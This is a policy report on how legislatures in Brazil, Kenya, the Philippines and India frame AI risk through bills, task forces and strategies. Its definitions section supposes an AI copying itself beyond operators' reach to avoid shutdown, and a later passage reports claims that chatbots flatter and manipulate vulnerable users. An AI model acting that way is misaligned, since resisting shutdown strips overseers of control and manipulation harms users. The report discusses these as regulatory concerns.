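# How legislatures in the Global South frame AI risk

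## The bills, task forces and strategies, and where they stand

Legislatures in Africa, Asia and Latin America have been writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for the past few years, but most of these laws are still drafts. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, publishes a list called *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) and updates it every month. By May 2026 it covered 68 countries. The entries range from Brazil, which had more than 40 AI bills before its Congress, to Burkina Faso, where members of the transitional assembly had asked a minister what the government was doing about AI.

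The people who write these texts disagree about what the danger is. Many worry about violations of rights, such as software that rejects a loan applicant because of race. Others worry about lost jobs, fabricated videos or their country falling behind richer ones. A few fear that AI will cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Drafters frame AI risk by choosing which harms to name, whom to blame for them and what remedy to offer.

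A bill's remedies often indicate how it frames AI risk. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that Kenya's AI bill carried prison terms of up to two years for offences that include harmful deepfakes (realistic but fabricated video, images or sound). Such penalties fit the view that the danger comes from people who misuse AI. The Philippine draft would fund computing access for Filipino researchers and promote AI use in small businesses and schools, according to the Philstar article *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026). Those measures make sense if the danger lies in going without the technology.

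Discussions of AI catastrophe use some specialized terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build, mostly in the United States and China. The term covers the newest models that the US company OpenAI offers through ChatGPT, but not a Nairobi lender's credit-scoring program, even if that program affects more Kenyan borrowers. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction, for instance by giving a small group working instructions for a pathogen that kills millions. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an operator might order a shutdown after the system has already copied itself to machines that the operator cannot reach.

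The pathogen example involves no loss of control, because the model does exactly what its users ask. A law against one danger may therefore not cover the other. People who fear loss of control are often thinking of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. One Philippine bill addresses it by name.

### What each kind of text can do

A bill is a proposed law. In Brazil, Kenya and the Philippines, bills like the ones discussed here must pass two chambers and then go to the president before anyone has to obey them.

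Philippine bills open with an explanatory note, which gives the sponsor's reasons and has no legal force. Representative Bernadette Barbers ends her note to *House Bill No. 73* by hoping that the bill will help the Philippines get the most out of AI while limiting its harms. Her signature follows, and then the formula "Be it enacted by the Senate and the House of Representatives". Operative provisions, the clauses that create a duty, right, power, penalty or budget line if the bill becomes law, can appear only after this formula. Some sections after it still oblige nobody to do anything, such as the short title and declaration of policy that come first in *House Bill No. 13*, by Romualdez, Romualdez and Acidre.

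The distinction between a bill's note and its clauses matters for judging how seriously a legislature takes a danger. A sponsor can warn of human extinction in the note and then write clauses that deal only with labels on synthetic video. A court might use the note to interpret an unclear clause, but it could not fine anyone under the note.

In June 2026 the Philippines had about 40 AI bills in the House and 7 in the Senate, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026). They covered matters as different as AI education, labour protection and new government councils. The House committee has asked a technical working group, a small group that redrafts bills with outside advice, to draft a substitute bill. This is a single text that would replace the 40 House bills, and a clause from any of them will reach the floor through the substitute only if the drafters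 include it. The number of bills is therefore a better guide to how many members want to act on AI than to how close the country is to a law.

A task force is a temporary group that a government or a chamber appoints to study a question. It can hold hearings and recommend a text, but its recommendations are not binding. Colombia set up such a group in October 2024, a commission of members from both chambers, to review the AI bills before them. The Inter-Parliamentary Union still listed several of those bills as under discussion in 2026. Meanwhile, a much narrower act of July 2025 raised the country's penalties for identity fraud that uses AI.

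A national strategy can set priorities for ministries and estimate their cost, but it does not raise the money or legally bind companies. Kenya launched a five-year AI strategy in March 2025. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine* put the cost at no less than 152 billion Kenyan shillings by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure. The minister responsible, William Kabogo, promised to send Parliament an AI bill within months, but the bill that the Senate took up a year later came from an individual senator.

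Guidelines from a ministry or a regional body are also advisory. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued two guides on AI, in 2024 and 2025. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026), in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, point out that neither is binding. They acknowledge that this gives governments with very different capacities some flexibility, but object that it may leave people with more or less protection depending on which country they live in.

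### The risk-tier law

Many of the broader bills propose risk-tier laws, which sort AI systems by level of risk and attach heavier duties to the higher levels. The usual model is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It permits high-risk systems but subjects them to special duties, usually because of the sector in which they are used. A third group carries transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. Most other software faces no new duties.

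When a company sells a bank a program for scoring loan applicants, the company is the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it. European law treats such a program as high-risk, so the provider has to test and document it before selling it, and the deployer has to assign competent staff to oversee it.

The risk tier depends mainly on how a system is used. Almost no duties apply to a language model that drafts shopping lists, but the same model becomes part of a high-risk system when it is used in a program that ranks job applicants. This approach works well for harms tied to a particular setting, such as a hiring office or a hospital, but less well for dangers that come from a model's general capabilities. The EU added separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable models.

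The Inter-Parliamentary Union lists Morocco, Peru and Türkiye among the countries outside the EU whose legislation the EU AI Act has influenced, and names the Act as the inspiration for Brazil's main bill. CIO Africa's *Kenya tables AI bill proposing regulator, risk rules and penalties* also links Kenya's bill to the Act. Brazil's bill classes AI risk as excessive, high, medium or low, according to Tersandro Vilela's summary for the news site BSB Capital after the Senate vote. It would ban systems of excessive risk, including weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

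### Why these four countries

Brazil, Kenya, the Philippines and India have taken different routes. Brazil has a comprehensive bill that one chamber has already passed. Kenya's first attempt at a dedicated AI law is in the Senate, where a committee wants to stop it. Philippine legislators have filed bills on nearly every kind of AI risk, including catastrophic risk. India has relied mainly on guidelines from the executive, so concern about AI does not necessarily lead to an AI law.

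Four countries cannot represent the Global South. The term covers the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and it is more a political grouping than a geographic one. By income alone it would include China, which builds frontier AI and so has influence over the technology that Kenya lacks. Chile is usually included too, although the World Bank classes it as high-income. Its Chamber of Deputies passed an AI bill in October 2025. In Algeria, by contrast, the government was still preparing a draft, and a parliamentary seminar in June 2025 focused on tougher penalties for cybercrime. It is hard to think of a claim about "the Global South's view of AI" that would be true of all these countries.

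### Stages in December 2026

None of the four countries has a comprehensive AI statute in force.

| Country | Main text | Sponsor or author | Stage in December 2026 | Body that would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023 | Senator Rodrigo Pacheco | Senate passed it on 10 December 2024; Chamber of Deputies was still discussing it on 1 October 2026, the latest official notice | A national system for AI regulation under the data protection authority (ANPD) |
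| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 (Senate Bill No. 4) | Senator Karen Nyamu | First reading on 2 April 2026; the committee's advice not to proceed was in the news on 4 December | Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner |
| Philippines | Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act, the short title of House Bill 13 | Representatives Martin Romualdez, Andrew Julian Romualdez and Jude Acidre (House Bill 13) | In a House technical working group; latest reported meeting on 13 July 2026 | Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence, in House Bill 13; the group's choice is open |
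| India | India AI Governance Guidelines | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Ministry published them in November 2025; advisory, so they need no vote in Parliament | No new regulator; existing ones apply existing law |

Brazil's bill has gone furthest, but it has since stalled for a long time. The Senate passed it after almost 200 amendments and a deal between the party blocs, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The official record, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, shows that it went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 for revision, in which one house reviews what the other has passed.

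The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee with 33 full members and one rotating seat. Its only task was to give an opinion on this bill, under the Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). Such committees normally run for the equivalent of 40 plenary sessions and can be extended, according to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança*. This one had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025, although its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had said he would bring it to a vote, as Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported that December.

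On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The latest official update, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), reports that on 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

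Headlines from early December about Brazil regulating "big techs" refer to a separate competition bill. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, describes it as meant to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. The Chamber has passed the bill and sent it to the Senate.

Brazil's executive has proposed a companion bill to create the national system for AI regulation, according to a May opinion piece in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026). Enforcement partly depends on this second bill, so the deputies have to settle both.

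In August, the parliamentary monitoring site Mzalendo still listed Kenya's bill as waiting for its second reading, the general debate on a bill's principles (*The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, 2026). In October, Ngugi reported that the Senate's committee on information, communication and technology had rejected it on the ground that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) adds that the committee wants legislation to wait until the country has a national AI policy, which the ministry began drafting with outside experts in November 2025. The committee's recommendation does not end the bill, but it makes a second reading much less likely.

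If the bill passed, its main enforcer would be a Commissioner whom the President nominates and appoints with Parliament's approval. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026) lists qualifications that include a master's degree in a field such as computer science, law or ethics, and ten years' experience in a relevant field. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 already covers some automated decisions.

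In the Philippines, President Marcos had approved a national AI strategy by October 2025, and Representative Migz Villafuerte, who chairs the House committee on information and communications technology, supported a regulatory framework to go with it, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Bicol solons back PBBM's call for AI regulatory framework* (2025). The working group held its second meeting on 13 July 2026 under Representative Javier Miguel Lopez Benitez, according to UP-CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*, a notice from a research centre at the University of the Philippines. About 60 people from agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups took part. The draft under discussion shares its short title with House Bill 13, but the group can depart from that bill's contents, for instance by choosing the separate regulatory agency that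 Barbers proposes instead of the bill's council. After the working group, the text still has to pass the committee, the full House and the Senate.

India has no comparable bill. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted the guidelines for the ministry, which can revise them without Parliament's approval.

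## The view that AI risk is a violation of rights: Brazil's Bill 2338

Brazil's Bill 2338 rests mainly on the view that AI is dangerous because it violates people's rights. On this view, the typical victim is someone whom a bank, welfare office or police force has judged using software and who cannot find out the reasons for the decision. The remedy is to give that person legal claims against the organisations that built and used the software.

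### The argument for rights against the system

A program that learns from past decisions tends to repeat them. Suppose a bank spent years refusing applicants from poor and mostly Black districts. Software that learns from the bank's records may keep refusing them because of their postcodes, even without data on their race. A rejected applicant sees only the refusal and cannot compare her file with those of people who got loans. She therefore has little evidence to take to court, and the bank has little reason to look for any. Ordinary discrimination law is of limited use to people who cannot see how a decision was made.

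Brazilian digital-rights groups made a broader form of this argument soon after the bill appeared. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) warned that AI would entrench and worsen structural discrimination unless its makers took responsibility for transparency and diversity from the design stage on.

Speakers took the argument further at a seminar that the Chamber's special committee held in Fortaleza in November 2025. *Informação Técnica*, by two of the Chamber's consultants, Carneiro and Fernandes, summarizes their remarks. Deputy Luizianne Lins said that AI already helps to decide, on the basis of skin colour, who counts as a suspect. The linguist Júlio Araújo argued that bias is inequality that software has turned into automatic calculation, not a mathematical defect. He also criticized the bill's first principle, the "centrality of the human person",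 objecting that this abstract person is never Black, Indigenous or from the urban periphery. He wanted companies to break down their impact assessments by race, gender and territory.

The loss of liberty is the gravest harm on this list. One critic told Brasil de Fato that using AI to assess the risk of crime was "a disaster", and wanted police to use facial recognition only with a judge's authorization and a legal basis. The critic worried that these systems make more mistakes about some groups because those groups barely appear in the training data.

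The advocates argue mostly from how such systems work and from inequalities that Brazilians already know. The seminar summary does not count the people who lost credit, benefits or liberty because of an algorithm, so it gives little idea of the scale of the problem. But the advocates also object that these systems are secret, and a right to an explanation would help produce the missing figures.

### What the Senate passed

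Senator Pacheco's original text, which the Senado Federal published in 2023, aimed to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. The Senate passed a later version in December 2024, which is still before the National Congress. In that version the protection of rights still comes first, but the bill also aims to stimulate responsible innovation and competitiveness.

Article 5 gives rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's level of risk. People have the right to know that they are dealing with AI, to have their privacy and personal data protected, and to demand that unlawful bias be corrected. Such bias includes indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule, such as one based on postcodes, puts a group at an unlawful or abusive disadvantage.

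Article 6 adds rights for people affected by high-risk systems. They can ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, point out two limits. Companies can withhold trade secrets from an explanation, and they have to honour these rights only as far as the state of the technology allows. Zanatta and Rielli work at Data Privacy Brasil, an advocacy and research group whose co-director helped draft the bill, and they supported the compromise despite these limits.

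#### Prohibited systems

Article 13 bans AI systems of excessive risk, including those that induce people to harm themselves or others, predict from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime, or help to produce child sexual abuse material. It also bars public authorities from scoring people on their social behaviour and using the scores unfairly to control access to services. Zanatta and Rielli give the example of a chatbot that plays a character and encourages harmful behaviour, which would be banned. They cite the death of a 14-year-old American who had used one compulsively.

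The ban on autonomous weapons does not cover AI developed and used solely for national defence, which Article 1 exempts from the bill. The ban could therefore apply to an armed police drone but not to a purely military one. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposed keeping the defence exemption but making it subject to due process and the law's principles.

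Under the bill, police may not use live facial recognition or other live remote biometric identification in public places, with four exceptions. They may use it to investigate crimes with a judge's authorization, to search for victims and missing people or respond to imminent threats to life, to pursue people caught committing a serious crime, and to recapture fugitives or carry out court orders. Data Privacy Brasil opposed this technology throughout 2024.

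The bill is also unclear about which crime-prediction programs it bans. Article 13 bans using someone's traits or past behaviour to assess their risk of offending, yet Article 14 lists profiling by administrative authorities to predict offences as merely high-risk.

#### High-risk systems and their duties

The high-risk list in Article 14 has twelve entries. Several concern decisions about a person's prospects, such as hiring and dismissal, admission to a school or university, and eligibility for public assistance. Others involve physical danger, including self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis, and the control of water and electricity networks. The rest mostly concern the state's power over individuals, for instance in courts, policing, and border control. The list excludes systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or have no influence on the decision.

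Providers and deployers, which the bill calls developers and applicators, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before putting it on the market. They must update this algorithmic impact assessment over the system's life and publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets. A public body that finds risks it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce must stop using the system. The same rule applies to companies that run public services, but the bill has no such rule for other private companies.

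Companies may first run a simpler check to find out which risk level applies. The Senate's rapporteur, Gomes, explains in *Complementação de Voto* that this preliminary assessment used to be compulsory, but he made it a voluntary good practice in the name of economic freedom. A company can therefore make the initial judgment about whether its system is high-risk, though the regulator can reclassify it.

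#### Regulator and fines

A network of regulators would enforce the bill. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate the network and write general rules, while existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors. ANPD would also cover sectors without a regulator. According to Zanatta and Rielli, senators had dropped the idea of one central authority by mid-2024, and businesses in many industries wanted to avoid concentrating power in a new agency.

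The bill caps fines at 50 million reais per violation and, for companies, at 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. Regulators could also suspend a system or forbid the use of a database. Anyone who develops, supplies or uses a prohibited system would face at least a fine, and a company would also have to suspend its activities in part or in full.

### A refused loan

Suppose Ana applies for a loan through her bank's app, and a scoring program the bank bought refuses her. Her first right is notice that she is dealing with an AI system, which the bank must give with a standard icon or symbol. Article 5 requires this for every AI system.

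Her other rights depend on whether the program is high-risk. Unlike European law, the list of high-risk systems before the National Congress does not name credit scoring. It covers systems that decide who gets private services "considered essential", and the regulator for the sector, presumably the Central Bank, would have to decide whether a consumer loan is one. If it decided that a loan is not essential, Ana would still have her Article 5 rights and any rights under the 2018 data protection law. That law lets people request a review of purely automated credit decisions, but does not require a human to carry it out. Credit scoring, one of the standard examples of how AI can violate rights, might therefore fall outside the bill's strongest protections.

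If the Central Bank does list consumer loans, Ana can ask for an explanation, and the bank has to give one free of charge, in plain language and within a reasonable time. It tells her that two unpaid phone bills counted against her, though it can keep the exact formula secret. Ana contests the result because the bills belong to another woman with the same name, and she uses her right to ask for a human review. An employee then has to look at her file, but the bank doesn't have to give her the loan.

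Article 8 waives human supervision if it is demonstrably impossible or takes disproportionate effort, provided that the company adopts effective alternatives. A bank with millions of applicants might argue that individual reviews fall under this exception.

If the bank refuses to review the case, Ana can complain to the regulator or sue, alone or with others. Normally she would have to prove her claim, but Article 37 shifts that burden to the other side if she is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes her claim too difficult to prove. Even a quick vote in the Chamber would not help her soon, because most of the law takes effect two years after publication. The prohibitions and the rules on general-purpose models apply after 180 days.

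### What "systemic risk" means in the bill

Article 4 of the bill defines systemic risk as "potential negative adverse effects" of general-purpose and generative AI "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". This definition focuses on rights rather than on large-scale catastrophe, and it differs from the term's usual meaning in finance, where one failure could bring down a whole system.

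The test is therefore harm to rights. A catastrophe could meet it, since mass death violates the right to life, but so could a chatbot that discriminates against many of its users. The definition does not treat these as different kinds of danger. It has no threshold for the number of deaths, a model's capabilities or, unlike the EU's rules, the computing power used in training, and it does not mention loss of control. It does cover more than individual complaints, because it includes "social" rights, which in Brazil's constitution include health, education and work.

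Article 29 requires anyone who develops a general-purpose or generative system to make the first assessment of its expected level of risk, including possible systemic risk. If there is a systemic risk, Article 30 requires the developer, before commercial release, to record its tests, manage reasonably foreseeable risks where technically feasible, document the risks it could not reduce, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 30 does not forbid the developer to release a model even if the remaining risks are grave.

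Some senators wanted to limit these duties to systems in the high-risk category. Gomes rejected their amendments, saying the duties already applied only to systems with systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk has been less disputed. Data Privacy Brasil suggested changes to many parts of the bill in 2025 but kept this definition word for word in its proposed text.

That submission does show that the rights view can also cover newer systems. Data Privacy Brasil asked for a right not to suffer abusive manipulation by AI, arguing that chatbots flatter their users, imitate human relationships, and may draw vulnerable people into paranoia or a distorted sense of reality. Chatbots can do all this without a bank or ministry making a formal decision about anyone.

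### What has held the bill up

To hear many sides, the special committee scheduled hearings from June to September 2025, beginning with what AI is and how other models of regulation work (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). Some of the main disputes were left over from the Senate.

#### Copyright payments

Under Article 65, a company that trains AI on protected works has to pay the rights holders, who can negotiate alone or as a group. The amount should reflect the company's size and the effect of the AI's output on the market for the originals. Foreign authors qualify only if they live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. Article 64 lets rights holders refuse permission, and Article 63 exempts non-commercial research by universities, museums and libraries, among others.

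These clauses brought the bill its most famous supporters, including the musicians Chico Buarque and Caetano Veloso, who signed a letter to the senators. They also brought it opponents, including Senator Marcos Rogério, who wanted to remove copyright from the bill because he thought it too complex for a general AI law. According to a client alert from the law firm Demarest, *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026), the questions still open in March 2026 included payment, ways to opt out, and whether developers could publish summaries of their training data instead of listing every work.

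In August the Social Communication Council, which advises Congress, discussed whether AI companies should pay journalists and other content producers (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026). Experts and government representatives wanted to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026), but this does not settle how much the companies should pay.

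#### The regulator's legal basis

Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies. A senator proposed Bill 2338, but it would give a federal agency new tasks. Article 45 seems to account for this problem, since it only "authorizes" the executive to establish the regulatory system. Articles 53 and 54, however, directly create an advisory council and an expert committee. A company facing a fine might argue in court that the regulator's powers had no valid basis.

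The executive's companion bill should reduce that danger, because it comes from the president. IAB Nacional (2026), a lawyers' institute, reproduces the bill's text, which accompanied presidential Message 1,845. Besides enforcement, the bill covers statistics on AI use, research for technological autonomy, and certification to limit AI's environmental impact.

#### Social media algorithms

An earlier draft classed AI used in internet applications, including social media, as high-risk. Gomes removed this entry in December 2024 after three senators proposed amendments. He argued that it was too generic and that the law must never threaten freedom of expression. He also rejected a proposal to treat the large-scale distribution of content to children as high-risk.

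At that point Gomes still defended a related rule, which let regulators add systems to the high-risk list for endangering reliable information or the democratic process. He noted that the United Nations and the G20 had endorsed the idea of information integrity. The text that the Senate passed omitted this rule too. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes had dropped two such provisions at the opposition's request. It quoted a critic who called this a further dilution but thought the effect might be small, because information integrity remained among the law's founding principles. Article 77 of the final text also leaves the moderation and recommendation of online content to a separate law, although Gomes had rejected an amendment to that effect in committee.

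In a University of Brasília thesis, Pereira (2025) calls the exclusion of the big platforms the bill's central contradiction. The exclusion is awkward for a law about rights, because a hiring program used by one company can be high-risk while a recommendation algorithm that reaches most of the country is not on the list. At the Fortaleza seminar, a speaker from a union-backed institute complained that technology companies had used legislators to strip the bill of its substance. But Gomes's worry about speech is serious, because a regulator that can classify recommendation systems gains some influence over what people read.

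#### Cost to innovation

Industry is open to some regulation. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, acknowledged that the lack of an AI law creates legal uncertainty and called for clear rules that would also promote innovation. A speaker from IBM in Fortaleza supported regulating each use of AI according to its risk and making clear what every company in the chain is responsible for. But the opinion piece in Jornal Empresas e Negócios warned that the bill could create the unpredictability it is meant to end.

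The Senate had already made concessions. Besides making the preliminary check voluntary, the bill sets lighter rules for startups and allows supervised trials (regulatory sandboxes) in which regulators can suspend some requirements. Zanatta and Rielli recount that, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, Gomes also removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. At the Fortaleza seminar, André Lucas Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede answered the remaining complaints by saying that the bill is more flexible than the European law and that companies could meet most duties by documenting their work.

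Startupi noted that the delay left companies without a general AI law while they had to adapt immediately to the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign. Another dispute concerns Redata, a policy to attract data centres. Fernandes opposed plans to fold it into Bill 2338 because he thought it would deepen Brazil's dependence on foreign technology and ignore environmental damage.

### The bills of February 2026

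Two deputies introduced bills while the committee was still working. Demarest describes Bill 704 as a set of principles that would direct national AI policy towards fighting corruption and reducing inequality. The bill would favour uses such as checking public contracts for overpricing, forbid systems that reinforce inequality, and require social impact assessments.

Bill 762 is stricter. It deals with "high-impact or critical" systems, whose suppliers would need certification and a business registration before operating in Brazil. Consumers could claim compensation for a system failure without proving fault, and would have a right to human review of harmful automated decisions.

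Demarest's short alert mentions nothing in either bill about frontier or general-purpose models. It may omit details, but a special duty on the largest developers would clearly have interested the firm's clients, so the two bills probably add nothing specific on frontier AI. Bill 762 might still affect it indirectly. If regulators classed a frontier model as critical, its developer would need a certificate, which is a stronger check than the documentation Bill 2338 requires.

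In June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved another, narrower bill that stays close to the original concerns. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) lists human review, deletion of personal data and audits against algorithmic discrimination among the bill's provisions. If Bill 2338 remains stalled, Ana might get some of her rights from this bill.

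### Harms without an identifiable victim

Ana can use her rights because she knows she was refused a loan. Other harms have no identifiable victim who could complain. If a recommendation algorithm makes millions of voters slightly angrier, none of them can show a personal loss, though the election result may change. A model that could help someone build a pathogen violates nobody's rights until someone uses it that way. A regulator that waited for complaints might learn of both dangers too late.

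Supporters of the rights view have a good reply in Brazilian law, which recognizes diffuse interests, such as the interest in clean air, that belong to an indefinite number of people at once. Article 11 of the bill before the National Congress allows collective lawsuits to protect these interests, so a case does not need an individual victim. Data Privacy Brasil proposes involving the public earlier by letting civil society groups that represent such interests take part in impact assessments.

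Some of the bill's other tools do not depend on a complaint either. Companies would have to report serious incidents, including threats to life, critical infrastructure and the democratic process. ANPD could take preventive measures if it had evidence, or a well-founded fear, that a company might cause irreparable damage.

This reply is stronger for some harms than for others. A collective lawsuit requires a breached duty, and the Senate removed much of what might have applied to social media and elections. In the pathogen case, the regulator has to learn of the danger before anyone acts on it. But Article 1 exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions, and incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Until a model's release, ANPD would depend largely on what the developer chose to look for and record. A rights-based law could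 require more, such as outside testing for dangerous capabilities to protect everyone's right to life, but Article 30's duties for general-purpose AI do not include such testing.

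## The view that present harms to work and trust come first: Kenya and the Philippines

Several legislators in Kenya and the Philippines want AI law to start with harms that their voters already know, above all lost jobs and fabricated images, voices and video. A woman who finds her face in a pornographic video knows at once that someone has wronged her, whereas Ana, the rejected loan applicant, might never learn why the bank turned her down. The woman wants the video removed and its maker punished. Bills based on this view therefore rely heavily on criminal penalties, and they offer workers severance pay or retraining.

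### The case for starting with known harms

Filipinos have seen many fabricated videos. *Regulating Risk*, Menon's review of Philippine AI bills for the Foundation for Media Alternatives, recounts that the actress Angel Aquino testified before the Senate after pornographic deepfakes of her spread online. Someone also imitated President Marcos's voice in a video that seemed to show him ordering an attack on China. Senator Ronald Dela Rosa shared a deepfake of student interviews about the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte, then defended it because he agreed with its point, according to the Inquirer opinion piece *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026).

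Worries about work centre on outsourcing companies, which answer calls and process paperwork for foreign clients. Guanzon (2026), in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*, reported from Davao City that AI helps outsourcing workers reply faster, correct their grammar and manage heavy workloads. They have low pay and demanding shifts, and they fear that the same software will eventually replace them.

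One argument for putting these harms first is that they are already happening, as with the deepfakes that hurt Angel Aquino. Another is that local authorities have more power to act on them. Police in Nairobi can arrest a local man who fakes a candidate's voice, but they cannot inspect a laboratory in California. An objection is that the largest harms, such as an engineered pandemic, may not have happened yet.

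Supporters can answer that a legislature has limited time and should spend it where it can do some good. That answer holds only if the present harms are as serious as supporters think, which is easier to show for deepfakes than for job losses.

### Kenya's bill

#### The court petition

Two weeks before Kenya's AI bill appeared, three activists challenged the state's use of AI without such a law. They asked the High Court in Kerugoya to stop the government from deploying "high-risk" systems until the court had ruled on their case, according to Citizen Digital's *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*. They warned that deepfakes and disinformation could distort the 2027 general election, and also raised the effects on workers and privacy.

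Justice Edward Muriithi refused the temporary ban on 5 February 2026, according to Nairobi Leo (2026). He thought the request too broad to grant before hearing the other side, but he certified the case as urgent and set a hearing for 19 February. Nation adds that he told the petitioners to serve their papers on Parliament as well as the ministry. A later iAfrica article on the bill mentions only that the court "issued an order" in response to the petition, which could mislead readers into thinking the court had halted the systems.

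Five weeks later, on 12 March, another High Court judge, Bahati Mwamuye, did suspend Kenya's automated traffic fines after petitioners argued that drivers were entitled to a hearing first, according to JURIST's *High Court suspends automated traffic fines system, testing due process rights*. So Kenyans can already use the constitution against some automated systems, at least when they object to a specific one.

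#### Four risk levels and a Commissioner

*The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026), the Senate's summary of the bill, lists the concerns behind it as the originality of academic and creative work, lost jobs, redundant skills and children's use of AI. The summary has no official legal status, but it describes the bill's main duties and offences in detail.

The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels according to the danger they pose to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or society:

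| Level | Systems it covers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Those that pose "severe threats" | Using one is an offence, unless regulations allow it |
| High | Those used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration | Assessments before deployment, documentation, entry in a public register |
| Limited | Those with moderate risks | General disclosure duties |
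| Minimal | Those with negligible risks | General disclosure duties |

The high-risk level is very broad. It would cover Ana's loan without any argument about whether credit is essential, because finance is on the list. Agriculture is too, so a phone app that helps farmers recognize maize disease might need the same assessments as a program that screens job applicants. The digest lists no banned practices at the top level. The minister would set the detailed criteria and examples in regulations, so members would vote on the bill without knowing exactly what they were prohibiting.

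Anyone who supplies or deploys a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights beforehand, keep records of its data and make its decisions explainable. According to iAfrica, people could also challenge automated decisions about jobs, loans, welfare and insurance, and have a human review them.

The Commissioner could inspect premises and records, summon witnesses, demand information from companies, and issue enforcement notices or fines. The office could also audit systems already on the market and hand some of its powers to existing regulators. The Parliament of Kenya describes the office as independent, but the President could remove the Commissioner for incompetence, among other grounds, if the minister recommended it. Updates to the risk levels would also go to the minister as recommendations. A Commissioner might therefore hesitate to restrict a system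 that the government used.

#### The duty to assess job losses

Providers whose AI affects employment would have to assess its impact on the workforce, including possible job losses. They would then have to reduce the harm, for instance by working with national and county agencies to retrain workers. The Commissioner would write guidelines on vocational training and on incentives for AI that creates jobs, and an advisory committee would suggest ways to help workers change occupations.

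Suppose a call centre in Nairobi buys a chatbot from an American company and plans to dismiss 200 people. The digest places the duty to assess job losses on the provider, so the American company would have to estimate them at a business it does not run. The call centre, which decides whom to dismiss, might have no duty to assess anything because it is a deployer. The provider would commit an offence if it skipped the assessment. Completing the assessment and then retraining nobody would not be that offence, although the Commissioner might still take action.

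A separate, more ambitious clause would require designers and deployers to ensure that AI systems "enhance rather than replace human capabilities". Read literally, this might rule out the chatbot altogether, along with much ordinary automation. The clause's effect on jobs is hard to predict because the minister would have to explain in regulations how a system can enhance human capabilities.

#### Likeness without consent

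The bill would make it an offence to generate, deploy or distribute AI content that uses someone's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if the content causes or is likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation or a breach of privacy. Someone could therefore commit a crime by sharing a video they had no part in making.

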